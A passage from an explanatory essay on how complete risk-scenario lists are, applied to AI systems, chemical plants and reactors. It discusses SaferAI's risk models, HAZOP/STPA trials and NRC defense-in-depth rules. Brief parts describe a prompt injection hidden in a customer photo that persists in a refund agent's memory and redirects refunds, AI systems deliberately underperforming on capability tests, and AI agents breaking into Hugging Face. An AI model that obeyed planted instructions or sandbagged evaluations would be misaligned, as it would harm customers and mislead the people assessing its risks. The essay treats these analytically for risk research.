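That belongs in the top likelihood band, which starts at odds of 1 in 10, although none of the 20 scenarios belongs there individually. A careful reader could notice this from a second table that counts the scenarios at each level. Omissions also affect a maximum differently from a sum. Leaving out any number of lesser scenarios doesn't change the maximum, but if the worst scenario is missing, the second worst becomes the headline result.

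For risks that nobody is aware of or understands, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessments, exploration of new failure modes and an "ample buffer" in the estimates. When assessors disagree, they discuss their reasons, and the report uses the highest remaining estimate. This makes the estimates for listed scenarios more cautious, but it doesn't account for unlisted scenarios, which have no estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't fully address unknown unknowns, and that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples it supplies.

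They also let assessors decide when they have searched an aspect enough, as long as they write down why. Counting the scenarios that turned up only once, as in the Good–Turing estimate, would be firmer evidence than a feeling of having finished. Experts who reviewed the framework liked its structure, and the spreadsheet that implements it was in early user tests when the paper appeared, but neither fact shows how many real harms the search would find.

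### What the EU code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) combines an open search for risks with a fixed list of risks. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to identify large-scale ("systemic") risks through a structured process, using what they know about the model, similar models and past incidents. Whatever the search finds, they also have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They then write scenarios for each risk.

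The fixed list stops a developer from overlooking an inconvenient danger. A regulator can easily check that all four dangers are there, but it is much harder to check whether the open search was thorough. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that the code and similar frameworks offer few detailed methods for finding hazards. Because the code focuses on large-scale risks, a shop also can't rely on the model's developer to have thought of double refunds.

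### Measuring what a search missed

Two teams that search separately can estimate how much both of them missed. If one finds *a* scenarios, the other finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, then

estimated total = a × b / m.

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. The second assumption is badly wrong for accident scenarios.

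Suppose the refund agent has 100 harm scenarios, and each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each of 50 obvious ones and a 10 percent chance of finding each of 50 obscure ones. Each team then finds about 50, with about 41 on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 61. Together the teams have found 59, so they conclude that about two are missing, when the true number is 41. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that the lists are complete. A small overlap is better evidence that scenarios are missing, provided the teams haven't just described the same ones in different words.

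Later accidents provide a harder test. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, says that when a study is done properly, its report includes the accidents that later occur. "Properly" includes having a competent leader, expert team members, current drawings and a separate study of startup and shutdown. The institute attributes most misses to clients who refused that separate study. It sells HAZOPs, and its definition of "properly" has so many conditions that it can nearly always explain away a miss. But the Moerdijk explosion happened during a startup, so the advice to study startups separately seems sound. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a startup is the day the shop switches to a new model or a new refund policy.

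Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, but to measure coverage, one would also need to know how many major incidents the analysis would not have prevented.

Leveson describes a blind trial at a fertilizer plant that she considers the most scientific comparison of HAZOP and STPA. An experienced HAZOP team had studied the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The team missed the need to close a gas supply valve when one unit shut down, and this contributed to a hydrogen fire. Experienced STPA analysts who knew nothing of the fire later studied the same system, using only information from before the plant opened. Both methods found many of the same physical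 failures.

The trial shows that a competent team can make 436 recommendations and still omit an important one. The trial is a poor way to rank the methods because it used a plant where HAZOP had already missed something. Suppose two methods each independently find 90 percent of accident causes. The second will still find 90 percent of the causes that the first missed, so it will look far better even though the two are equally good. A fair trial would choose the accidents before anyone checked either list. It would also count the recommendations, since a long enough list will include almost anything.

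EPRI ran a blind study on a reactor's high-pressure coolant injection system to see which of several methods could identify an accident, according to the slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*. From its research on digital controls, EPRI concluded that no single existing method could handle all the hazards, and suggested combining two of them. Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA with fault trees. These results are a reason to use more than one method on an AI system, but they don't show what share of hazards any method finds.

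Researchers have had more success measuring how completely teams identify safeguards than how completely they identify possible accidents. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards* (2025) examined how fully HAZOP teams list existing safeguards, such as pressure safety valves. Completeness varied significantly with the study leader's experience and tended to improve when teams repeated a study. Researchers can count the valves a team missed by checking a plant's drawings, but they have no comparable record of the accidents it missed.

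### Full tables and missing scenarios

A category of AI harm, like "incorrect output" in a software taxonomy, can cover many scenarios without describing any of them specifically enough to be useful. In the AI Risk Repository's classification by cause, "AI system, unintentional, after deployment" includes the double refund, the leaked address and many accidents that nobody has imagined. A scenario such as "the agent pays again before the first confirmation arrives" is specific enough to help someone choose a test or a safeguard.

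More specific scenarios bring a different problem, because the number of combinations grows faster than anyone can examine them. If the refund agent has 30 aspects, they form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. At ten minutes each, examining all the pairs would take about 73 hours, and examining all the groups of three would take about 17 working weeks.

Some dangers need three aspects together. Suppose the agent reads photos, remembers earlier conversations and pays refunds without approval. An instruction hidden in one customer's photo could then stay in its memory and redirect later customers' refunds. This attack fails if any one of the three aspects is missing. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go through the pairs in a table, but rely on catalogues of known and imagined threats for larger combinations. That is a sensible use of time, but the search is therefore systematic only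 for single aspects and pairs.

Incident records can't fill this gap, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. Suppose the refund agent makes 1,000 mistakes, half of them underpayments and half overpayments. If 20 percent of the underpaid customers report the mistake and 1 percent of the overpaid customers do, the shop records 100 underpayments and 5 overpayments. An analyst working from these records would conclude that about 95 percent of the mistakes hurt customers, and might never look for the flaw that causes the agent to overpay and costs the shop money.

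*Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor's study of a chemical plant, set a more modest standard for completeness. It requires analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they haven't investigated. A systematic search can meet much of that standard because it records every cell in the table, including the empty ones. After an accident, the shop can use this record, which an unrecorded brainstorm wouldn't provide, to see whether its team never reached the relevant cell, considered the danger and dismissed it, or had no cell for it. It would then know whether to spend more time searching, question its estimates or add a category.

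The search can also be worth the effort long before it is complete. Once someone has written down the double refund, a programmer can prevent it by having the payment system reject a second payment for the same claim.

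## Whether missing scenarios dominate AI risk estimates

A search can miss most of the scenarios and still catch most of the risk, if the missing ones are rare or mild. People who say that missing scenarios "dominate" AI risk estimates could mean either of two claims:

- The majority claim is that missing scenarios carry more than half of the total risk. The completeness factor (modeled risk divided by total risk) is then below 0.5.
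- The uncertainty claim is that doubt about the missing share makes the total more uncertain than doubt about the modeled inputs does.

Suppose analysts model the ways an AI system could cause some serious harm this year and estimate a probability of 1 percent, with an interval from 0.3 to 3 percent, a factor of 10. They also think the completeness factor is between 0.05 and 0.8. If the modeled part is exactly 1 percent, the total is between 1/0.8 = 1.25 percent and 1/0.05 = 20 percent, a factor of 16. In this example, completeness contributes more uncertainty than the modeled part, though not by much.

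If the two uncertainties are independent and lognormal, together they give a total between about 0.8 and 29 percent, a factor of 37. Knowing the inputs exactly would narrow that range to a factor of 16, and knowing the missing share exactly would narrow it to a factor of 10.

Other ranges for the completeness factor give different answers:

| Completeness factor | Total, if the modeled part is 1% | Factor between the limits | Majority claim | Uncertainty claim |
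|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2.5–5% | 2 | True | False |
| 0.05 to 0.8 | 1.25–20% | 16 | Undecided | True |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.1–1.7% | 1.5 | False | False |

With inputs like these, the uncertainty claim requires it to be plausible that the list has caught less than a tenth of the risk. The completeness factor can't exceed 1 if the modeled part is right, so its range can span more than a factor of ten only if its lower limit is below 0.1. If the inputs were uncertain by a factor of 100, the lower limit would have to be below 0.01. More uncertain inputs therefore make the uncertainty claim harder to establish, but they don't affect the majority claim.

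### The argument from open-endedness

The usual argument that the missing part is large for AI has four premises:

1. A risk total covers only the scenarios that somebody listed.
2. Listing works when a system's function, environment and physics are bounded.
3. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed function, stable set of users or settled abilities.
4. No comparable class of systems has a long record from which to estimate the total risk independently.

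If this argument is right, the list of scenarios probably misses most of the risk, or at least nobody can tell how much it misses. The people who build quantitative models of AI risk accept parts of the argument.

### What the modelers leave out

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published three papers on risk modeling in December 2025. In the first of them, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break an attack into steps and estimate the probability of each. Where an attacker can complete a step by any of several independent routes, the probability of success is

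P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

Modelers normally add a "leak" term to such a formula, to stand for routes that the model omits. With a leak of probability *q*, it becomes

P = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters and don't claim to have included every route, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

Suppose a criminal can enter a company's network through a phishing email (20 percent) or a software flaw (10 percent). The formula gives a 28 percent chance of entry. Adding a 10 percent leak for all other ways in combined raises this to about 35 percent, a quarter more. If an attack has six steps and the model understates each by the same proportion, the true probability is nearly four times the modeled one, and the completeness factor is about 0.25. The majority claim can therefore be true even of a scenario on the list, because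 the model can miss most of that scenario's probability.

The modelers reduce this problem by keeping some questions broad. An expert who estimates how likely a nation-state attacker is to get into a network can allow for routes that nobody has written down. If the modelers split that question into specific routes, they will inevitably miss some. To test whether an expert would catch bad numbers, they also falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model before sending it to him, and he objected to all three. Deleting a step or a route and seeing whether the reviewer notices would be a useful test of coverage.

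Much larger omissions occur in the choice of scenarios. The methodology sorts cyberattacks by attacker, target and method, and its example categories give 560 combinations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes the nine scenarios that SaferAI's team modeled, which range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The team favored common attacks and merged similar ones, so the nine may account for a large share of the losses, but nobody has estimated that share. The team had no equivalent of the nuclear rule that everything screened out must add up to less than 5 percent.

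SaferAI's researchers say they wanted a "total risk" figure, but found that scenarios had to be very detailed before anyone could estimate them credibly, so they gave up some breadth for depth. Wisakanto and colleagues instead favored breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

The criticism that totals are incomplete doesn't apply directly to SaferAI's results, because SaferAI doesn't present them as a total, but it does apply to Murray and colleagues' proposal to use such results to set risk limits. They would start with a limit for a whole category of harm, work out how the modeled scenario relates to that category, and scale the limit down accordingly. That scaling requires a completeness factor, which nobody has. Suppose society tolerates $1 billion a year in expected losses from AI-assisted cybercrime, and the modelers judge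 that a ransomware scenario represents a fifth of those losses. The scenario's limit is then $200 million a year. If the scenario really represents a twentieth, a system that just meets the limit causes $4 billion a year in expected losses.

Some companies don't yet have risk models to check for missing scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft's framework 0 percent for using and publishing risk models in all its risk areas, because it found no evidence of a model for any of them. The evaluation also asks for justification that the company has made an adequate effort to map all possible risk pathways. This is a sensible request because a company can document its effort even though it can't prove that its map is complete.

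### Bounded machines had incomplete lists too

The premise that listing scenarios works for bounded systems is too generous. A reactor is about as bounded as a complex machine can be, yet the original scope of reactor risk assessment captured only about two fifths of the calculated risk at the NRC's study site. The suggested margin for a typical new spacecraft implies a completeness factor of one fifth. Reactor lists improved because analysts had decades of accidents and near misses to learn from, and because the plants changed little while analysts corrected the lists, whereas AI developers often replace a model within months.

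This history is better support than open-endedness for the claim that missing scenarios account for most of AI risk. The first lists of scenarios for an unfamiliar technology have often missed more than half of the risk, and AI analysts are writing such lists. The pattern isn't certain to hold, though, and the Delta rocket was apparently an exception.

Wisakanto and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect trouble with AI, which is that nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts and combine their failure rates, as an engineer can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. They compare modeling modern AI to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation." Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's third paper, that developers have no first-principles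 blueprint of a model's internal logic, because training fits that logic to data.

The comparison with a self-rewriting control system is too strong for most systems in use. A released model usually stays the same until its developer updates it. Its surroundings, such as its tools, stored memories and users, change in the meantime, and that is enough to keep its uses and abilities unsettled, as the late discoveries about language models show. But a company can build something fairly bounded from an open-ended model. The online shop's refund agent has one job, one payment system and a $200 limit, and a careful team could list a good part of what might go wrong with it. The premise about open-endedness fits a model offered to the public much better than it fits that agent.

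### An endless list can have a finite risk

Even if all four premises are true, the majority claim doesn't follow from them, because a few scenarios can carry nearly all the risk in an infinite list. If each scenario carries half as much risk as the next larger one, the seven largest carry more than 99 percent of the total, however many others exist.

Now suppose that risk falls more slowly, so that the tenth scenario carries a tenth as much as the first and the hundredth carries a hundredth. If there are 10,000 scenarios, the top 100 carry 53 percent of the total. If there are a million, they carry 36 percent. The claim that missing scenarios carry most of the risk is therefore false in the first case and true in the second, even though the analysts have listed the same 100 scenarios. The listed scenarios carry these shares only if they are the 100 largest, and analysts who list what comes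 to mind may miss some of those.

Whether missing scenarios dominate therefore depends on how steeply risk declines from the highest-ranked scenarios to the lower ones. Touzet and colleagues grant that AI's general-purpose nature makes exhaustive scenario building difficult, and reply that analysts should concentrate on the scenarios that contribute most. That is a good use of limited time, and it works well if risk declines steeply. But analysts can rank only the scenarios that somebody has written down, so ranking can't show how steeply risk declines among the rest.

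In SaferAI's methodology paper, Murray and colleagues concede that their selection of scenarios leans toward attacks that have been common in the past. Experts had suggested newer combinations, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. Murray and colleagues think the bias may be justified because novel scenarios are likely to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. In effect, they reject the claim that missing scenarios make up most of the risk, at least for novel cyberattacks over one year, but they give no figure.

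Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. SaferAI's attackers range from hobbyists to nation-states, so the grid didn't include an AI agent acting on its own, and SaferAI treats loss of control as a separate area of risk. The break-in shows that a new kind of attacker could appear within the 12 months. But the reported damage was tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that people attribute to cybercrime, so the break-in doesn't refute the judgment about risk.

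The judgment also holds only for a limited time. Murray and colleagues say in their cyber report that entirely novel AI threats would need a different modeling approach. Their method starts with how often an attack happens without AI and estimates how much AI increases that frequency. If amateurs never attack uranium-processing equipment today, the starting frequency is zero, and the estimate stays at zero whatever the multiplier.

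### Records from which to estimate the total

Everett and Dezfuli consider the need for a prior belief about the total risk a minor constraint, because most engineering is "evolutionary, rather than revolutionary" and people usually have some idea of how often a type of system fails. They add that someone with no belief about the total would have no reason to suspect that causes were missing.

If earlier lists of scenarios for similar AI systems left things out, an analyst can suspect that hers does too, even if she has no idea of the total, but she can't quantify the gap.

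AI lacks a comparable record for some harms more than for others. Cybercrime existed long before language models, and several organizations estimate its total cost. Adding up the losses that SaferAI's nine models give for a world without AI, then dividing by an estimate of all such losses, would give a rough completeness factor for attacks that don't require AI. The estimates of total losses are poor and the models cover overlapping types of attack, so the result might be several times too high or too low. It would still be better evidence about the missing share than anything now available, though it couldn't cover attacks that only AI makes possible.

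The methodology paper points out that the lack of attacks with biological weapons in recent years puts an upper bound on their past frequency. That bound may not hold if AI makes the weapons easier to produce. For loss of control, there is no baseline frequency without AI. The premise that no comparable class exists is therefore false for ordinary cybercrime, partly true for biological attacks and close to true for loss of control.

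A defender could answer that released language models form a class, and that each new one is an evolution of the last. This helps with common failures, but the record is too short for rare ones. A hundred model-years without a given kind of catastrophe would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only frequencies above about 3 percent per model-year. The later models in that record would also be much more capable than the earlier ones.

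### The inputs are very uncertain too

The uncertainty claim requires a comparison with the modeled inputs, which for AI are themselves poorly known. SaferAI's team asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and put the same questions to language models simulating experts. The models' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by as much as 70 percent.

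These factors multiply, so reducing two of them by 70 percent reduces the total by a factor of about 11. Murray and colleagues found that the human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates also varied more when the AI was assumed to be more capable.

A gap between two groups of estimators isn't an uncertainty interval, and the language models may be worse at the task. They sometimes predicted a smaller effect from a more capable AI, which makes little sense. But they supplied the estimates of AI's effect for the other eight scenarios, so doubt about them affects most of the results. If the inputs leave a scenario's risk uncertain by a factor of 30, missing scenarios dominate the uncertainty only if the completeness factor could plausibly be as low as 0.03. That is possible for loss of control but hard to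 believe for today's cybercrime, where most losses come from well-known kinds of attack.

Murray and colleagues also suggest that the largest source of uncertainty could instead be undetected AI abilities. Their estimates rely on tests of what an AI system can do, and those tests can miss abilities if testers don't try hard enough to bring them out or if the system deliberately underperforms. They expect that this possibility, if modeled explicitly, would dominate every other parameter, because it would mean the estimates for all scenarios were too low at once.

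Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the tests have missed important abilities, and that the true risk is then ten times the estimate. The average risk becomes

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 times the estimate.

Averaging over more scenarios wouldn't help, because they all share the same error. The error could be classed as parameter uncertainty, because the listed scenarios have wrong inputs, or as completeness uncertainty, because the model leaves out a cause that affects every scenario. The second classification makes it much easier to defend the claim that completeness uncertainty dominates AI risk estimates. Under either one, the remedy is better testing of the system rather than a longer list of attacks.

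Some omissions make the estimates too high. SaferAI's models don't include new defenses that companies might adopt in response to AI-assisted attacks. The modelers justify this by arguing that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do, but the effect of the omission could become large over several years. Everett and Dezfuli allow for overestimates by letting the completeness factor go above 1. Other simplifications make the estimates too low. The experts gave ranges for the average damage, so a rare attack that does a thousand times the average damage may barely affect the estimates. SaferAI recommends modeling such extremes separately.

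### List the outcomes instead

One objection to the open-endedness argument is that analysts don't need to list every path to harm, because they can list the outcomes, which are far fewer. A list of outcomes, such as a power grid failing or a bank losing its customers' money, can be complete even if analysts haven't identified every cause.

An analyst can easily make a complete list of outcomes, but the list doesn't include their probabilities. To estimate those, the analyst needs either a record of how often each outcome happens or a model of the paths that lead to it. The case for listing outcomes instead of scenarios is strongest for harms with good records, such as payment fraud, where a bank can track its total losses and notice an increase without knowing the cause.

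It also works where engineers can protect against an outcome directly. In an aviation example from Touzet and colleagues, an airliner has to be able to climb even if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff, whatever the cause. A shop can likewise cap its refund agent's total payments per day, which limits the loss from double refunds, hidden instructions in photos and tricks nobody has thought of. There is no such cap for a model that has given someone dangerous advice. Touzet and colleagues think that the opacity of current AI is an obstacle to strong guarantees about its behavior.

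### Model the steps that every path shares

Many paths to a catastrophe may pass through the same few necessary steps. Someone who wants to start an epidemic with an engineered pathogen has to obtain or make it, produce enough of it and release it. If the chance that any such person has a working pathogen this year is 1 in 1,000, the chance of an attack with one this year is at most 1 in 1,000, however many plots the analysts failed to imagine.

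For harms that require scarce materials or skills, the best reply to the open-endedness argument is to bound a step that every path needs. Specialists can check that a step is necessary much more easily than they can check that every path has been listed. They can still be wrong. For example, a bound on making a pathogen doesn't cover someone stealing one from a laboratory.

Cyberattacks fit less well, because attackers have many substitutes for most steps. Modelers can still look for the steps that take the most resources. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and others, who drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and treated any step that took at least 10 percent of an attack's resources as a bottleneck. An AI system that greatly reduces the resources needed for such a step could help with many attacks, including ones that nobody has modeled. Identifying bottlenecks helps defenders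 decide where to put defenses, but it doesn't set an upper limit on total risk. For loss of control, people disagree about which steps are necessary, so a bound would depend on whose account is right.

### Compare options instead of totals

If two versions of a system have the same missing scenarios with the same risk, the omission doesn't affect the difference in risk between them, just as the unlisted flood didn't change how much a third pump reduced the reactor's risk. This objection holds for small changes to one system, such as a new filter for phishing requests. It fails for the decision that matters most to a regulator, which is whether to release a new model. An unreleased system can't cause harm through public use, so the missing scenarios of public use add risk only to the option of releasing it. Missing scenarios also affect the comparison when a new model has abilities or tools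 that the old one lacked.

SaferAI mostly reports ratios of risk with AI to risk without it, and omitted scenarios could make the true ratio higher or lower than the modeled one. Suppose the listed types of attack cost $100 billion a year without AI and $150 billion with it, a ratio of 1.5. If the unlisted types also cost $100 billion without AI and rise by half, the ratio for all attacks is still 1.5. If new types of attack then add another $50 billion, the ratio rises to 350/200, or 1.75. But SaferAI's team chose scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers, so AI may affect the unlisted types less. If it doesn't affect them at all and no new types appear, total losses rise only from $200 billion to $250 billion, a ratio of 1.25.

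### Learn from small failures

AI systems handle so many requests that developers may soon discover a missing scenario. If a system handles a million requests a day, a flaw that causes harm once in 10 million requests will cause harm about every ten days. The chance that it causes none in 90 days is about 1 in 8,000. Once developers notice the harm, they can add the scenario to their list or fix the flaw.

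This is a strong reply for wrong answers, small frauds and mistaken payments, as long as somebody notices the failures and the system doesn't change too quickly for the lessons to apply. But experience removes the frequent scenarios and leaves the rare ones. A flaw that causes harm once in a billion requests has a 91 percent chance of staying hidden for the same 90 days. If the frequent flaw costs $1,000 each time and the rare one costs $1 million, the rare one carries ten times as much risk. A developer who learned from every failure in the first three months would most likely still have missed most of the risk.

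### Any new technology

The last objection is that one could have made the same complaint about railways, electricity or the first computers. Nobody could list everything people would do with those either, and an argument that applies equally to every invention doesn't help anyone decide which ones to worry about.

The complaint was sometimes correct, however. Early reactor assessments, for example, left out fires. A criticism that applies to many technologies can still be true of each. Like Kaplan and Garrick's reply about reactors, the objection succeeds against someone who treats incompleteness alone as a reason to stop building AI.

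It also works for harms that a new technology can cause only gradually or locally. Early electrical wiring started fires, and people learned from them before most houses had electricity. A flaw in a widely used AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of an update, so for such a harm, the earlier technologies are a poor guide to how much time people would have to complete the list.

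## Defense in depth and safety margins

Engineers build before they have a complete list of scenarios, and they add protections that can work without one. Defense in depth means placing independent barriers one behind another, so that safety doesn't rest on any one of them or on one analysis. The NRC glossary entry *Defense in depth* adds that this holds "no matter how robust" a single layer is. A safety margin is a gap deliberately kept between an expected or calculated value and the limit at which harm begins.

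In the first reactor example, counting the basement flood that the model had omitted raised the core damage frequency from 1×10⁻⁷ to about 1×10⁻⁵ per year. Suppose the reactor stands inside a containment, a strong sealed building that fails to hold the radioactive material in one core damage accident out of ten. Radioactive material then escapes about 1×10⁻⁶ times per year instead of 1×10⁻⁵. The containment reduces the risk from the flood tenfold, even though nobody had thought of the flood, because it can hold radioactive material whatever damaged the core. But this works only if the flood doesn't disable the containment too.

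A safety margin can absorb loads that nobody predicted. Suppose engineers expect the pressure in a tank to reach 6 bar and build the tank to withstand 10. If a chemical reaction missing from their analysis adds 3 bar, the tank is undamaged, but if it adds 5 bar, the tank bursts. The lining that held at Davis-Besse had some spare strength like this. But a margin helps only with surprises that affect the quantity it was set for. The tank's extra strength doesn't help if someone leaves a valve open and the contents run out.

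### What the NRC asks of plant owners

An owner who wants to change the terms of a plant's license can use a PRA to support the request. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the main guide for such requests, sets five principles:

- The change meets current regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defense in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small.
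- The owner monitors the effects afterward.

A low calculated risk mainly helps the owner meet the fourth principle, and the owner must still meet the other four. In the guide, defense in depth serves partly as protection against "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms," which by definition are missing from the PRA and from traditional engineering analyses. The guide describes four layers: a design that makes disturbances rare, systems that prevent core damage, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through siting and evacuation. The owner must check each layer and can't rely on PRA results alone to show that the balance among them remains reasonable.

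If the owner of a riverside plant wants to inspect its watertight doors less often and the plant's PRA omits floods, the calculated increase in risk is zero. But under the guide, engineers also consider whether a change weakens an existing defense against a common-cause failure. The doors keep a single flood from disabling several pumps, so an engineer can see the problem without knowing how often the river floods.

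The guide treats equipment as preferable to "programmatic activities" such as inspections and training. It also states that barriers can't always be fully independent. For example, a broken steam generator tube threatens more than one barrier at once.

The guide is much less useful on margins. The owner must meet the approved codes and standards, and either meet the existing safety limits or propose new ones with enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data. The guide doesn't specify how much margin to leave for scenarios missing from both the analysis and the data.

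There is also no formal test of how much defense in depth is enough. In comments on a draft of the guide, the Nuclear Energy Institute pointed out that in 2016 the NRC's commissioners had advised against developing one. The institute feared that the draft's list of factors might be too prescriptive.

### The margin that Section 9 leaves out

Drouin and colleagues write that analysts deal with unknown omissions by other methods, "such as safety margins, as discussed in Section 9." Section 9 of their guidance describes how NRC staff review an owner's application, but it sets no margin for unknown omissions. Instead, it adjusts the depth of the review to the gap between the calculated risk and the NRC's acceptance guideline:

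| Calculated risk | Usual treatment |
|---|---|
| Below the guideline by about a factor of 10 or more | Lightest review, generally no audit of the PRA |
| Within a factor of 10, but not close to the guideline | Closer review, audit unlikely |
| Slightly below or above the guideline | Audit likely, extra protective measures expected |
| Clearly above the guideline | Rejection, unless the change reduces the plant's overall risk |

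The factor of 10 could serve as an informal margin. A plant whose estimated risk is a tenth of a limit on total risk would stay within that limit even if its PRA had captured only a tenth of the actual risk. This margin would cover the largest margin ratio suggested for new spacecraft. But the NRC doesn't require it, and a plant just below the guideline can still get its change approved.

Unknown omissions also undermine the grading, because a missing scenario lowers the calculated risk, which can lead to a lighter review of the application. Staff first check whether the PRA's scope suits the application, and that check should reveal a missing flood model, but it can't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of.

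### Structuralists and rationalists

Regulators must decide how much to rely on calculated risk and how much on barriers they require regardless of the calculation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999) consists of a letter from the NRC's independent advisers and a paper by four of them. The committee was worried about "arbitrary appeals" to defense in depth, which it said had delayed changes that risk analyses seemed to support, including new rules for digital control systems and new limits on leaks from steam generator tubes.

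In the attached paper, Sorensen, Apostolakis and colleagues describe two schools of thought on defense in depth. Structuralists repeatedly ask, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" and require another protection in case it does. They want a containment and an emergency plan even if the calculated probability of an accident is very low. Rationalists use defense in depth to supplement the analysis. They start with numerical limits on risk, use a PRA to check that the plant meets them, and then add protections to compensate for the remaining uncertainty.

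The structuralist question works well for unknown scenarios because engineers can ask it without identifying a cause. For example, they can ask what happens if every pump fails without having considered that a flood could disable them all.

Engineers who ask this question can still miss an accident that gets past several barriers by one route. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of a leak from the high-pressure reactor system into connected low-pressure pipes. If those pipes burst outside the containment, coolant escapes where the containment can't hold it. Engineers working from the structuralist rules had not identified this accident. PRA revealed it by listing scenarios systematically, even though no such list is complete.

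Rationalists have more trouble, because they need to know how much uncertainty to compensate for. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed limits on the core damage frequency, the frequency of large early releases, and the uncertainty in the release frequency. If the calculated uncertainty exceeded its limit, the designers would have to add protection, such as a better containment, or reduce the release frequency until the uncertainty was acceptable. Since a PRA can't calculate all the uncertainty, the committee suggested making the limit on the calculated part strict enough to allow for the rest.

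That would work if the two parts increased and decreased together, but in the first reactor example they don't. Better data on the pumps would have brought the plant closer to passing without changing the risk from the flood left out of the model.

The committee conceded that, on a fully rationalist view, a plant might meet the release limit with no containment. Its example limit was 1×10⁻⁵ large early releases per reactor-year. Westinghouse's AP1000 has a reported core damage frequency of about 2.2×10⁻⁶, so it would meet this limit even if every core damage accident led to a large early release. But if unmodeled risk were four times the calculated risk, the total would be 1.1×10⁻⁵, just over the limit. The ratio of 4 comes from new spacecraft and may be too high for a reactor built largely from familiar parts, but a containment gives some protection even if the true ratio is unknown.

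The schools would agree that many older plants should have a containment. The median core damage frequency of about 5×10⁻⁵ is above the release limit, so rationalists would want one too. They disagree most about reactors with very low calculated risks, where small omissions matter most.

When analysts know about an omission, rationalists can prescribe a barrier. Fire models at the time left out smoke, which can damage sensitive equipment. The committee responded by requiring barriers against smoke, though it admitted that nobody could calculate how much these reduced the risk. In this case rationalists do what structuralists would have done, but they can do so only if they know that the models omit smoke.

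Sorensen and colleagues recommended a compromise, with structuralist requirements for the main layers and rationalist choices about the details within them. They called this pragmatic and expected the rationalist view to prevail once PRAs could treat most phenomena of interest. For unknown scenarios, nobody can tell from the PRA when that condition has been met. They also admitted that neither school has a reliable way to decide how much protection is enough. Both rely on informed people to discuss the uncertainties and agree.

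### American rules since 2025

The NRC has since begun to rewrite its rules. Executive Order 14300 directed a "wholesale revision" of them in May 2025, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Part 53, a new voluntary route for licensing reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026. NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) presents it as an alternative to rules written mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water.

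Part 53 keeps much of the compromise. Applicants must show both defense in depth and an appropriate level of safety on "comprehensive risk metrics," as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains. In its replies to public comments, the NRC insisted that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough." It also accepted systematic ways of evaluating risk other than a PRA. These alternatives could save the designers of a simple reactor a lot of work, but a simpler analysis can also leave out more.

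Some commenters wanted the rule to require "sufficient margin" between the risk and its limit. The NRC agreed with the premise but declined to add the words. It replied that a plant's margin can help determine how rigorous the analysis must be and which protections the plant needs, including those for defense in depth. This rationalist use of margins carries the same danger as the graded reviews, because an incomplete analysis can produce a large calculated margin and so appear to justify fewer barriers.

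The NRC has also changed its procedures. Its *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) made mandatory licensing hearings more flexible from May 15, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) reports that the agency also attached conditional expiry dates of January 8, 2027, to several regulations. Hearings give people outside the original review a chance to notice a gap, so less thorough ones could remove some protection against missing scenarios, even though neither change alters how a containment works.

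### When the layers fail together

Suppose a plant has three layers of protection and each fails in one challenge out of ten. If they fail independently, all three fail with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in 1,000. Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flood or a loss of power, defeats all three in 5 percent of challenges. Each layer still fails one time in ten overall, so in the other 95 percent of challenges it fails about 5.3 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail is

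0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.05,

or one time in 20. The shared cause makes the plant's protection 50 times worse, although none of the layers has become less reliable.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three layers with the shared cause | 1 in 20 |
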